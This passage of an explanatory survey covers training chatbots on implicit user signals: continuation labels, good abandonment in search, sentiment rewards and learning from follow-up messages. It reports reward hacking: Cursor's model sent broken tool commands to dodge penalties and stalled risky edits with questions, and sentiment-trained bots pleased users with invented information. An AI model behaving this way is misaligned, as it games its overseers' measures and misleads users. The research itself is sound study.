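Star ratings did worse than the continuation label on conversation length, but that measure clearly favors a reward model trained to predict whether users continue. The retry label also did poorly on length, but it did well on retention. Irvine and colleagues report no retention result for star ratings, so the ratings may be better than their length result suggests.

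Response speed also affects conversation length. When the researchers deliberately delayed responses by one second, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. Letting the reward model choose from eight responses instead of four made conversations 6.9% longer, so an extra two-second delay would have cancelled nearly all of that gain. Delays can also distort the training labels, because a good response is more likely to be the last in its conversation if it comes from a slow server.

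### What Chai did next

In later tests, Chai reported retention and engagement separately. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared several chatbots over 30 days and measured engagement as the share of each group active at a given time. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, retained fewer users at first than the comparison model but then lost them more slowly than any other system in the test. Its engagement was almost the same as the comparison model's. The system with the highest engagement picked one of three small chatbots at random to write each response. On day 20 it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and engagement.

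By 2025 Chai had stopped waiting 30 days for each result. Founder William Beauchamp called such tests "insanely slow" in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. Chai instead gave each new model to 5,000 users and ranked it by their ratings, which took about three hours. Beauchamp also described a simple reward model that predicts whether the user will respond, and said the app chose each message from 16 candidates. The faster tests let Chai try 20 to 50 models a day, but the 2023 results are a good reason to check any quick measure against retention from time to time.

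Chai now also trains the chatbot itself, rather than only choosing among a fixed chatbot's answers. It reports large-scale reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J. Reinforcement learning can produce hooks to keep users talking that would seldom have appeared among four samples. The 2023 experiment did not test the three labels under that much optimisation.

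### When the user leaves satisfied

A user who leaves an entertainment app may well have lost interest, but one who leaves a task assistant may have finished the task. Suppose the tenant asks how long her landlord has to return the deposit, reads the correct answer and closes the window. With $K=1$, that answer is labeled bad. If the assistant had said only that it depends, and she had needed two more questions to get the deadline, the first two responses would have been labeled good and the one that gave the deadline bad. An assistant trained on these labels would learn to spread its answers over several messages.

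Search engine developers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. They treated a click on a result as a success, and a query with no click and no further search as a failure. This worked less well once results pages began to show answers such as exchange rates and weather forecasts. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) used the term "good abandonment" for a query that the results page had answered without a click or another search.

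To estimate how often users abandon a search because the results page has already answered it, Li and colleagues examined abandoned queries from Google's logs in the United States, Japan and China. They judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query, counting a currency conversion, for example, but not advice on a job interview. The share that could have been answered this way ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These are upper limits, because the researchers judged what a page could have offered and couldn't tell whether users were satisfied.

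In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues gave 60 people short factual tasks on phones, such as finding a sports score, and asked whether they were satisfied. If a participant was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled the last query as satisfying and all the earlier ones as unsatisfying. Chai's continuation label does the reverse, marking the last response as bad and the earlier ones as good. Each rule suits its setting, because people stop looking for a score when they have it and stop reading a story when it bores them. A general-purpose assistant has both kinds of user, so neither rule will work for all of its conversations.

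The same researchers had crowdworkers judge abandoned queries from the logs of a phone assistant. The crowdworkers thought the user had been satisfied in 45% of the 3,489 queries in the final sample. A classifier that used reading times and swipes told good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy. More swiping was associated with less satisfaction, but total time on the page had no significant correlation with it.

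The problem has grown now that search engines write whole answers. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed recordings of search sessions at Microsoft. They considered 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful and 6.5% of 5,009 queries with clicks unsuccessful. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, so the percentages do not describe search as a whole, but they show that neither a click nor its absence is enough to tell whether a query succeeded.

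Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from scrolling, reading time and reworded queries. On abandoned queries, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for an earlier rule. Counting good abandonment as well as clicks can change which version a company launches. In one experiment, a new ranking model increased clicks, which alone would have suggested a clear success, but it reduced predicted good abandonment, and the combined measure showed no significant improvement.

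Chatbot developers could use the same approach by having judges read a sample of finished conversations and training a classifier on their verdicts. Rewording is a promising clue, because a tenant who asks the same thing three times and then leaves has probably given up. A tenant who asks once and leaves is harder to classify. A time limit such as Meta's ten minutes doesn't help, because she sends no further message whether she got her answer or gave up.

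The retry label is safer than continuation for this kind of use. It does not penalise the assistant for giving the tenant her date in a single message, although it also gives a good label to a useless answer that she abandoned without complaint. Another advantage is that a retry produces a second answer to the same message, which Chai's yes/no labels did not make use of. If the tenant rejects one letter and keeps the next, a developer can train on the two as a pair, since the conversation before them is the same. Some of those pairs will be misleading, because people also retry out of curiosity or settle for the second letter when they are tired of asking.

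## Training on the sentiment of the next message

Developers can train a chatbot on how pleased or annoyed the user's next message sounds. For example, a tenant who settles for a chatbot's second letter because she is tired of asking may write, "Fine, this will have to do." A label based on retries ignores that remark, and one based on whether the user continued the conversation counts it as a success. With BlenderBot, training on sentiment produced far fewer controversial responses than training on whether users replied at all. But when researchers later used sentiment as the only reward for another chatbot, it became more pleasant and completed fewer of its users' tasks.

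### From a message to a label

The method needs two models because the chatbot must choose its response before the user writes the next message. A classifier labels the emotion in each follow-up message in old logs. A second model then learns to predict that label from the conversation and the response alone, and developers use its predictions to score responses.

Pang and colleagues took two ready-made classifiers for the labelling. One had learned from tweets to sort messages into positive, neutral and negative, while the other chose between joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and neutral. Both struggled with very short messages, so the researchers required at least five words. For joy, the label is

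$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the next message reads as joy and has at least 5 words} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a letter that the tenant answers with "Thanks, that's great" gets the same label as one that made her swear, because her reply has three words.

The treatment of neutral messages matters even more. *WildReward* used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Counting neutral messages against the response labels 99% of those responses bad, compared with 17% if neutral messages count in its favour. Pang and colleagues tried both rules on BlenderBot.

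Developers can also leave unclear cases out of training, but a chatbot may learn to exploit the omission. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example of this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. The company at first discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool. The model then began to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never brought a bad reward. Similarly, if developers drop all neutral messages, a chatbot receives no penalty for answers that leave users with no opinion.

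### The BlenderBot experiment

The logs ran from August 2022 to January 2023. On a test set with equal numbers of joyful and other cases, the model that predicted joy was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar model for anger and disgust reached only about 55%, and Pang and colleagues dropped it. The low accuracy suggests that users' anger depended largely on things other than the response.

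For each test conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate responses and the predictor picked one. Five crowdworkers compared the pick with an ordinary BlenderBot response, and the majority vote decided the winner. Planted questions with obvious answers screened out careless workers. GPT-3.5 separately judged whether responses were controversial or unfriendly. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons the pick won minus the share it lost.

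| What the predictor looked for | Lead over baseline (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no predictor | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive sentiment, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

A provocative remark may get a reply, but seldom a joyful one, so the joy label does not reward the chatbot for provocation. The crowdworkers' instructions defined a good response as sensible, engaging and friendly, which may have favored the sentiment labels. Even so, the long-reply label had the largest lead, though its responses were no friendlier than the baseline's.

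Selecting for joy also made BlenderBot seek information more often, in 49% of its responses instead of 32.5%. Training on hearts, by contrast, had roughly halved the share of responses that ended in a question. The results differ because a user can give a heart and leave, but a good joy label requires a joyful message of five words. A response that ends the conversation therefore gets a bad joy label however happy the user is. Part of the increase came from the reranking itself, since picking the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability also raised the information-seeking share to 43%.

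### Which differences exceed chance

GPT-3.5 judged 200 responses from each version. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{200} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{200}}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

| Controversial responses | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, against baseline | +7.5 | −0.4 to +15.4 |
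| Positive sentiment, against baseline | −7.5 | −14.1 to −0.9 |
| Joy, against baseline | −8.5 | −15.0 to −2.0 |
| Joy, against any reply | −16.0 | −23.1 to −8.9 |

The rise under the reply label narrowly misses statistical significance. The drop under the joy label is significant, but the study compares seven versions with the baseline on six behaviours, and about two of those 42 comparisons would reach significance by chance. Only the 16-point gap between the joy and reply labels is too large to dismiss for this reason. No version in the first table differs significantly from the baseline in unfriendliness.

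GPT-3.5's classifications matched the researchers' judgments more than 90% of the time, but an error rate just under 10% would still exceed the entire 8.5% share for joy. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between versions rather than create one, so the gap between versions is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The evidence that people preferred the responses is weaker. The comparison for the reply label used only 100 conversations, and its interval runs from about −17 to +15 points, so the label did not beat the baseline but could be noticeably better or worse than it. Pang and colleagues collected a second hundred judgments only for versions that had done well in the first hundred, which tends to overstate how well those versions did. Joy won 73 comparisons and lost 54. The researchers report this as significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided test on those counts gives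 a p-value of about 0.09, so they may have used a one-sided test. Joy led by only 4 points against responses picked by BlenderBot's own probabilities.

### Rewards for sentiment and laughter

Three years earlier, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, had trained the chatbot itself on such signals. They let people chat online with more than 40 small dialogue models and kept 45,179 pairs of user message and response. They scored sentiment with a model that predicts which of 64 emojis would suit a message, then added up the predictions, with positive weights for happy emojis and negative weights for unhappy ones. For laughter, they counted strings such as "ha" and "lol".

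They also tried a reward for conversation length. In a conversation of $N$ utterances, utterance $n$ received

$$\gamma^{\,N-n} N$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount below 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the ninth utterance of ten earns 5 points and the first earns 0.02. Chai's continuation label does nearly the opposite, since it blames the responses closest to the end. Length turned out not to be higher for responses that users had upvoted, while sentiment and laughter were.

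The training was offline, meaning that the model learned from a fixed log and could not try out new responses on anyone. The algorithm estimates the future reward of each possible next word, and the estimate may be far too high for words that rarely appear in the log. In ordinary training, the model would try such a word and the estimate would be corrected. Offline training lacks this correction, and because it favours words with the highest estimates, it tends to favour the overestimated ones. One model trained this way, with a reward for questions, asked users things like "where did you say to me?"

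Jaques and colleagues added the penalty for drifting away from the original language model. They also ran the estimating network five times with random parts switched off and used the lowest result. The chatbots trained this way did better than those trained with existing offline methods, but no better than the original model. In the main comparison, users gave the original model 16.0 out of 35 on five ratings added together. One new version, trained on a mixture of eight rewards, drew the most positive reactions, with users laughing more and sounding happier. Yet they gave it only 11.3, a gap of more than three standard errors.

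The researchers also trained versions that each used a single reward, in two experiments with different starting models. The margins are 95% intervals for conversation quality on a seven-point scale.

| Reward | Quality, first experiment | Quality, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.65 (±0.46) | 3.11 (±0.41) |
| User's sentiment | 2.60 (±0.49) | 2.47 (±0.32) |
| User's laughter | 2.53 (±0.47) | 1.96 (±0.38) |
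| Conversation length | not reported | 2.20 (±0.40) |
| Up and down votes | 2.53 (±0.51) | 2.14 (±0.38) |

Sentiment ranked first among the rewards in both experiments, and Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that implicit signals work better than votes. The first experiment provides little support for this, because its margins of error are several times larger than the differences between rewards. Jaques and colleagues attribute the poor ratings mainly to repetition. With so little data, the models kept returning to the few kinds of exchange that had gone well. These models had about 77 million parameters, and a modern chatbot might not fail in the same way, but it would still be worth checking whether cheerful messages go with good ratings.

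### What the emotion is about

A follow-up message can be angry even if the response was good. The tenant may have arrived furious with her landlord, and an excellent letter won't change that. She may also be angry at the topic. Pang and colleagues warn that training a chatbot to avoid controversy could also make it avoid serious subjects, such as indignation at social injustice, where an angry message may mean that the user feels understood.

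Wording also misleads classifiers. "Thanks, but the sum is still wrong" and "oh great, another invented law" are both complaints, but the first opens politely and the second contains a word that usually signals pleasure. For *Reading Between the Lines*, researchers at Google found that their sentiment model often mistook pasted error messages for annoyance, so they had a language model remove the machine-written text and scored only what the programmer had written. The same problem would arise if the tenant pasted in a rude email from her landlord.

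Even when the emotion is about the response, it can also be a poor guide to the response's quality. Suppose the tenant asks whether she can still claim her deposit, and the deadline passed last week. The correct answer will disappoint her, but she may warmly thank the chatbot for a vague assurance that she has options. A chatbot trained on the sentiment of her next message would learn to give the assurance. Improving the classifier can't prevent this, because it would already be classifying her feelings correctly.

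### Language models as judges

Pang and colleagues used small classifiers to judge follow-up messages, but developers increasingly use language models. A language model can follow written instructions, take the surrounding conversation into account and return no verdict. In the Google study, a general-purpose model rated messages on a five-point scale and found sentiment in about 8% of turns, mostly negative. Human raters who saw the surrounding conversation agreed with 85% of its negative labels and 69% of its positive ones. The labels are therefore useful for finding problems but less reliable for identifying praise.

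Annoyed conversations in that study were also the longest, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A continuation label with $K=1$ would have marked about nine in ten responses in the annoyed conversations as good. Programmers' average sentiment over four weeks correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether they used the tool in the next four.

The same judge can give different ratings from one run to the next. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) therefore averages ten GPT-4o-mini ratings of how a simulated person feels, each scored −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. The reward for a response includes the person's feelings in later turns, with less weight on distant ones. If the rewards for two responses differ by more than a threshold, the pair is used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on better and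 worse responses without a separate reward model. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors, such as misreading politeness.

*WildReward* replaces positive and negative with a scale of satisfaction. Rejecting the response counts as 1, correcting an error as 2, engaging with the response as 3 and expressing satisfaction as 4. The judge calls a message neutral unless the evidence is strong, and the researchers exclude most neutral messages. From the remaining 186,000 examples, the reward model learns three probabilities, that the user's satisfaction exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The score is

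$$R = 1 + P(s>1) + P(s>2) + P(s>3)$$

so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give 2.7. A yes/no label would treat a mild correction and an outright rejection alike.

The researchers found 572 bad labels, about 0.3% of the data, in cases where a user had complained about a justified refusal. When they left these labels uncorrected, the smaller of their two reward models preferred refusing a sensitive request, such as forging a receipt, only 28.5% of the time. Correcting them raised this to 90.4%. However, the correction also lowered the model's preference for the helpful answer to harmless requests, such as writing an ordinary letter, from 97% to 72%. The paper does not discuss this drop.

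Using the larger reward model to pick pairs for DPO raised an open chatbot's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Using a reward model trained on conventional preference pairs raised it to 60.4. The larger reward model also did well on tests that pit a polished style against a correct answer. This is good evidence that satisfaction labels can carry information about accuracy, perhaps because so many of the negative messages are corrections. Developers can also use the content of those corrections, though *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports mixed results.

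### When pleasing the user is the reward

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested sentiment as a reward for a chatbot that finds and books things for people. A simulated user answered each response and reported an emotion, which counted as +1, 0 or −1. To keep the user's earlier mood out of the reward, the researchers generated several responses to the same message and compared the resulting emotions $e_i$:

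$$\text{reward}_i = \frac{e_i - \bar{e}}{\sigma_e}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is their average and $\sigma_e$ their standard deviation. Suppose four responses to a furious tenant leave her angry, angry, neutral and pleased. The average is −0.25 and the rewards are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. Merely calming her down earns a positive reward, because most of the alternatives failed to. If all four leave her angry, the set is uninformative and the researchers discard it. Ordinary logs seldom allow such a comparison, so a reward model trained on them can pick up moods that the response did not cause.

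*EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply for making a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. If these changes are simply added up, the total equals the difference between the user's final and initial states, so a chatbot gains nothing by annoying someone first and consoling them afterwards.

Feng and colleagues ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each version. Errors are details that the response left out or invented.

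| Reward | Tasks completed | Average sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Sentiment | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training on sentiment alone made the simulated users happiest but served them worst, with completed tasks falling by more than four standard errors. The researchers suggest that the chatbot could please the simulated user with invented or incomplete information, which is also the tenant's problem. With a different underlying model, task success rose slightly, from 47.5% to 49.8%, so the drop is not inevitable, but errors increased with both models.

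Human testers also tried the version with both rewards, but not the sentiment-only version. They rated their mood afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotion training. Each version received about a hundred ratings, and the researchers do not report the difference as significant. The version with both rewards asked for clarification more often and ended 22% of conversations warmly, compared with 10% for the version without emotion training. Han and colleagues had seen a similar drift towards warm endings when they trained on hearts.

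The reward can work much better when the user wants comfort. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations with simulated people in distress, using each person's final emotion score as the reward. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, with only a small loss in mathematics. However, by default the same language model simulated the distressed person in both training and the test, so the result partly measures how well the chatbot learned to score well with that particular model. During training, praise and expressions of empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. Wang and colleagues regard this as progress from shallow solutions to real empathy. Someone who is grieving might agree, but users with urgent practical problems, such as a tenant with a week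 left to file a claim, need advice.

Live evidence is scarce. In an A/B test at Cursor, training on users' responses reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, while the measure of whether the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how much of the reward came from the messages. The measure of kept edits is still a useful check, because programmers are unlikely to keep code just because the model was pleasant. At one point, though, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The measure of kept edits would not have revealed this, and Cursor noticed only because it was also tracking how often the model edited anything.

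## Learning from what the next message says

Sentiment labels discard most of what a user writes. Suppose the tenant replies to her letter, "I told you the deposit was $1,200, not $900." A sentiment classifier would label this as annoyance, but her message also identifies the mistake and gives the right figure, and developers can train on that content. Training on such messages from real conversations has improved some models and harmed others, partly because corrections and new requests look much alike.

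### Five kinds of feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sorted such messages into five kinds. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total. The examples in the table are the tenant's.

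| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I want a letter that asks for my deposit back" | 37 | 37% |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure he has only 14 days?" | 24 | 24% |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, the deposit was $1,200" | 18 | 18% |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 | 13% |
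| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 | 9% |

Different kinds of follow-up message give developers different information to train on. A correction describes a better answer, while "that's wrong" only marks the old one as bad. If a user rephrases a request and gets a better answer, developers can train on the two answers as a pair, much as they can after a retry. A request for clarification suggests that the answer was broadly right but incomplete.

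People do not always agree on what counts as feedback. When a second annotator reread the first 100 conversations, the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Mixtral, an open language model, did worse. Of the 134 cases it identified in the hand-labelled conversations, only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then ran it on the whole collection and extracted 173,859 examples. At the same error rate, nearly 100,000 of those would be false, although the researchers consider many of the false cases debatable.

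Researchers trained Mistral-7B, a model that had learned only to predict text, on 8,448 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 78% of comparisons. The figure was 75% after training on the same number of random chats, so most of the improvement came from training on conversations of any kind. Adding answers that users had called wrong raised the figure from 78% to 79%. The experiment used only whether feedback was positive or negative, so it didn't test whether using the content of the feedback would help more.

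### Informative about users, noisy for training

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* took up that question by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat, using the same five kinds of feedback. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25.

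Other studies of WildChat found much less. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in more than a million conversations. Of the follow-up messages, 55% were new requests, 36% further attempts with feedback, 7% plain repetitions and 2% praise. *WildReward* similarly classified most follow-up messages as neutral. The studies differ in both their samples and their definitions. If the tenant writes "now make it shorter", one researcher may count it as a complaint about length and another as the next step in the task.

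Praise was an unreliable signal. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were vaguer and slightly more toxic than average, and many came from users who were trying to persuade the model to break its safety rules and thanked it when it complied. The researchers therefore concentrated on negative feedback.

GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version it was given only the request, and in the other it was also given the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

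| Source and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. The researchers suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

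The tenant's case shows how this could happen. She asks for a letter, receives a good one, and then asks for a version that mentions her new address. GPT-4o-mini writes that version. Training the smaller model to produce it in reply to her first request, which didn't mention an address, teaches the model to add details it couldn't have known.

A capable model may also have little need for the user's complaint. A reward model given the complaint preferred the answer written using it in only 48% of comparisons on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. Many of the original answers came from weak models, and GPT-4o-mini could avoid their mistakes without the complaint.

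The researchers also tried ignoring the content of the feedback and training Vicuna only to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. This was no safer. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up message without having any model write a new answer. The chatbot instead rescores the old answer, token by token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The method has four steps:

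1. Take from the log the conversation so far, $x$, the response, $y$, and the user's follow-up message, $o$.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives each token of $y$ when it sees $x$ and the tokens before it.
3. Add $o$ to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. Compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Raise the probability of tokens that became more likely in step 3, and lower the probability of those that became less likely.

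The training signal for token $i$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before token $i$. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. The researchers call this method self-distillation because it trains the model without the follow-up to imitate the same model with the follow-up in its context.

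In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Before the follow-up | After the follow-up | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
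| wet | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

The comma is penalised most because it is where the model carried on instead of stopping. Once the model has written "YES, water is", the next word is almost certain with or without the complaint, so "wet" is barely penalised. Making the comma less likely after "YES" makes other continuations more likely, including ending the answer there. A single bad label for the whole response would have penalised "YES" too.

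The note in step 3 matters because the method works only if the model treats the complaint as guidance. If the model treated it purely as a forecast of the user's next message, it should assign a higher probability to the wordy answer, since a one-word answer would not have provoked that complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their signal tracks the user's hidden satisfaction, but under assumptions about users and models that they call idealised.

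If the user's next message changes the subject, for example to "What is 27\*4?", the old answer's probabilities hardly change, so training leaves the model almost as it was. Developers therefore don't need a separate classifier to remove such messages.

### Why silence teaches it nothing

If the user leaves after an answer, there is no message to add to the prompt in step 3, and so no second set of probabilities to compare. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat with many signs of dissatisfaction and requests for revision. About 6,000 of these ended after one answer and could not be used for training. The other 14,000 contained about 50,000 follow-up messages, but the last answer in each conversation had no follow-up. If every conversation ended with an answer from the chatbot, roughly 20,000 of 70,000 answers provided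 no training signal.

Learning from the next message avoids the continuation label's mistake of marking the final answer in every conversation as bad. A tenant who learns her deadline and closes the window produces no training signal, but neither does one who leaves in disgust. The model learns only from people who reply, and correcting for those who don't takes other methods.

### What self-distillation achieved

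Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on these real conversations. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers over reference answers, adjusted for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The ArenaHard column covers mathematics and coding.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
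| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat sample | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

The researchers give no margins of error for these scores. A simple win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 2.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B could be chance on its own. It is more convincing because the model also improved on the other benchmarks. The 8.2-point gain for Qwen3-4B is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers chose the learning rate by trying several on that model, and its ArenaHard score fell. They suspect that smaller models are less able to interpret the follow-ups.

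The improvement did not come from copying the logged answers, which older ChatGPT models had written. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

They also used simulated users to test whether the method could adapt a model to one person. For a user who preferred short, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When another user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. However, the researchers had told the simulated users to comment briefly on the answer and only about their stated preferences, and real users seldom give such clean feedback.

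The method also cannot distinguish good guidance from bad. If the tenant responds to a refusal with "just forge the receipt", the model may assign its refusal a lower probability in hindsight and learn to refuse less. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt on how to interpret such messages.

### Rewriting and filtering

Jin and colleagues had a model use the user's follow-up to rewrite its answer, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave it a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. A judge model compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers on held-out WildChat conversations. The win rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.5% to 52.0%.

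Most of that gain did not depend on the follow-up. In a control, the model wrote its new answers without seeing the old ones or the users' reactions, and training on those answers raised the win rate to 46.3%. The feedback therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 points, and for only half a point on AlpacaEval.

Filtering mattered more. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the originals, and they also removed low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain on the WildChat test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The lack of a comparable filter may help explain the losses on WildBench in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Filtering with a reward model also means that user feedback alone did not determine which changes counted as improvements.

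For requests without a follow-up, Jin and colleagues generated 64 answers to each and used the reward model to pick the best and worst, taking the user's tastes into account. This lets developers use the conversations that self-distillation discards, but the model's choices are guesses about what the user would have liked. Ten human judges preferred the models trained with the two methods to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons.

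These chat experiments used real users' messages. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced every answer those users had seen with one that Llama reconstructed from the surrounding conversation. Some complaints may therefore be about faults in ChatGPT's answer that Llama's version doesn't have.

The mathematics experiments used simulated users, who said things like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Human annotators had located these errors beforehand, so the simulated users had more information than most people who ask a chatbot for help with maths. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

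### Which requests should become habits

One message can contain a correction, a preference and a new task. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split such messages into parts before training. Suppose the tenant writes, "I told you it was $1,200. Make it friendlier. And how do I cook lentils?" Every valid answer to her original request needs the right sum, so the first part is a "Fix". She prefers a friendly tone, but a letter could be valid without it, so the second part is a "Spec". The question about lentils gives no information about the letter, so it is "Null".

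Only a Fix changes the model's default behaviour, through a version of self-distillation that shows the model only the correction from the message. A second component learns from the Specs. It takes the request and the finished answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or proposes a refinement. Null parts are not training targets.

On real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. If those classifications were right, about four-fifths of what users asked for should not become a habit of the model, which fits the losses that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found on WildBench. The main weakness of this method is that the model being trained also does the classifying.

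Training on real conversations raised the AlpacaEval score of Ministral3-14B, a larger model, by about 2.5 points to 66.4. Most of that gain disappeared when Li and colleagues treated Fixes and Specs alike, which gave a score of 64.6. With simulated feedback from the MemoryBench benchmark, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages raised it only to 49.6.

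Another way to stop one person's taste from becoming everyone's default is to store it separately. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, compared a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, in its first answer and in its answer after feedback. They averaged the difference over a user's conversations:

$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_{s,1} - h_{s,0}\right)$$

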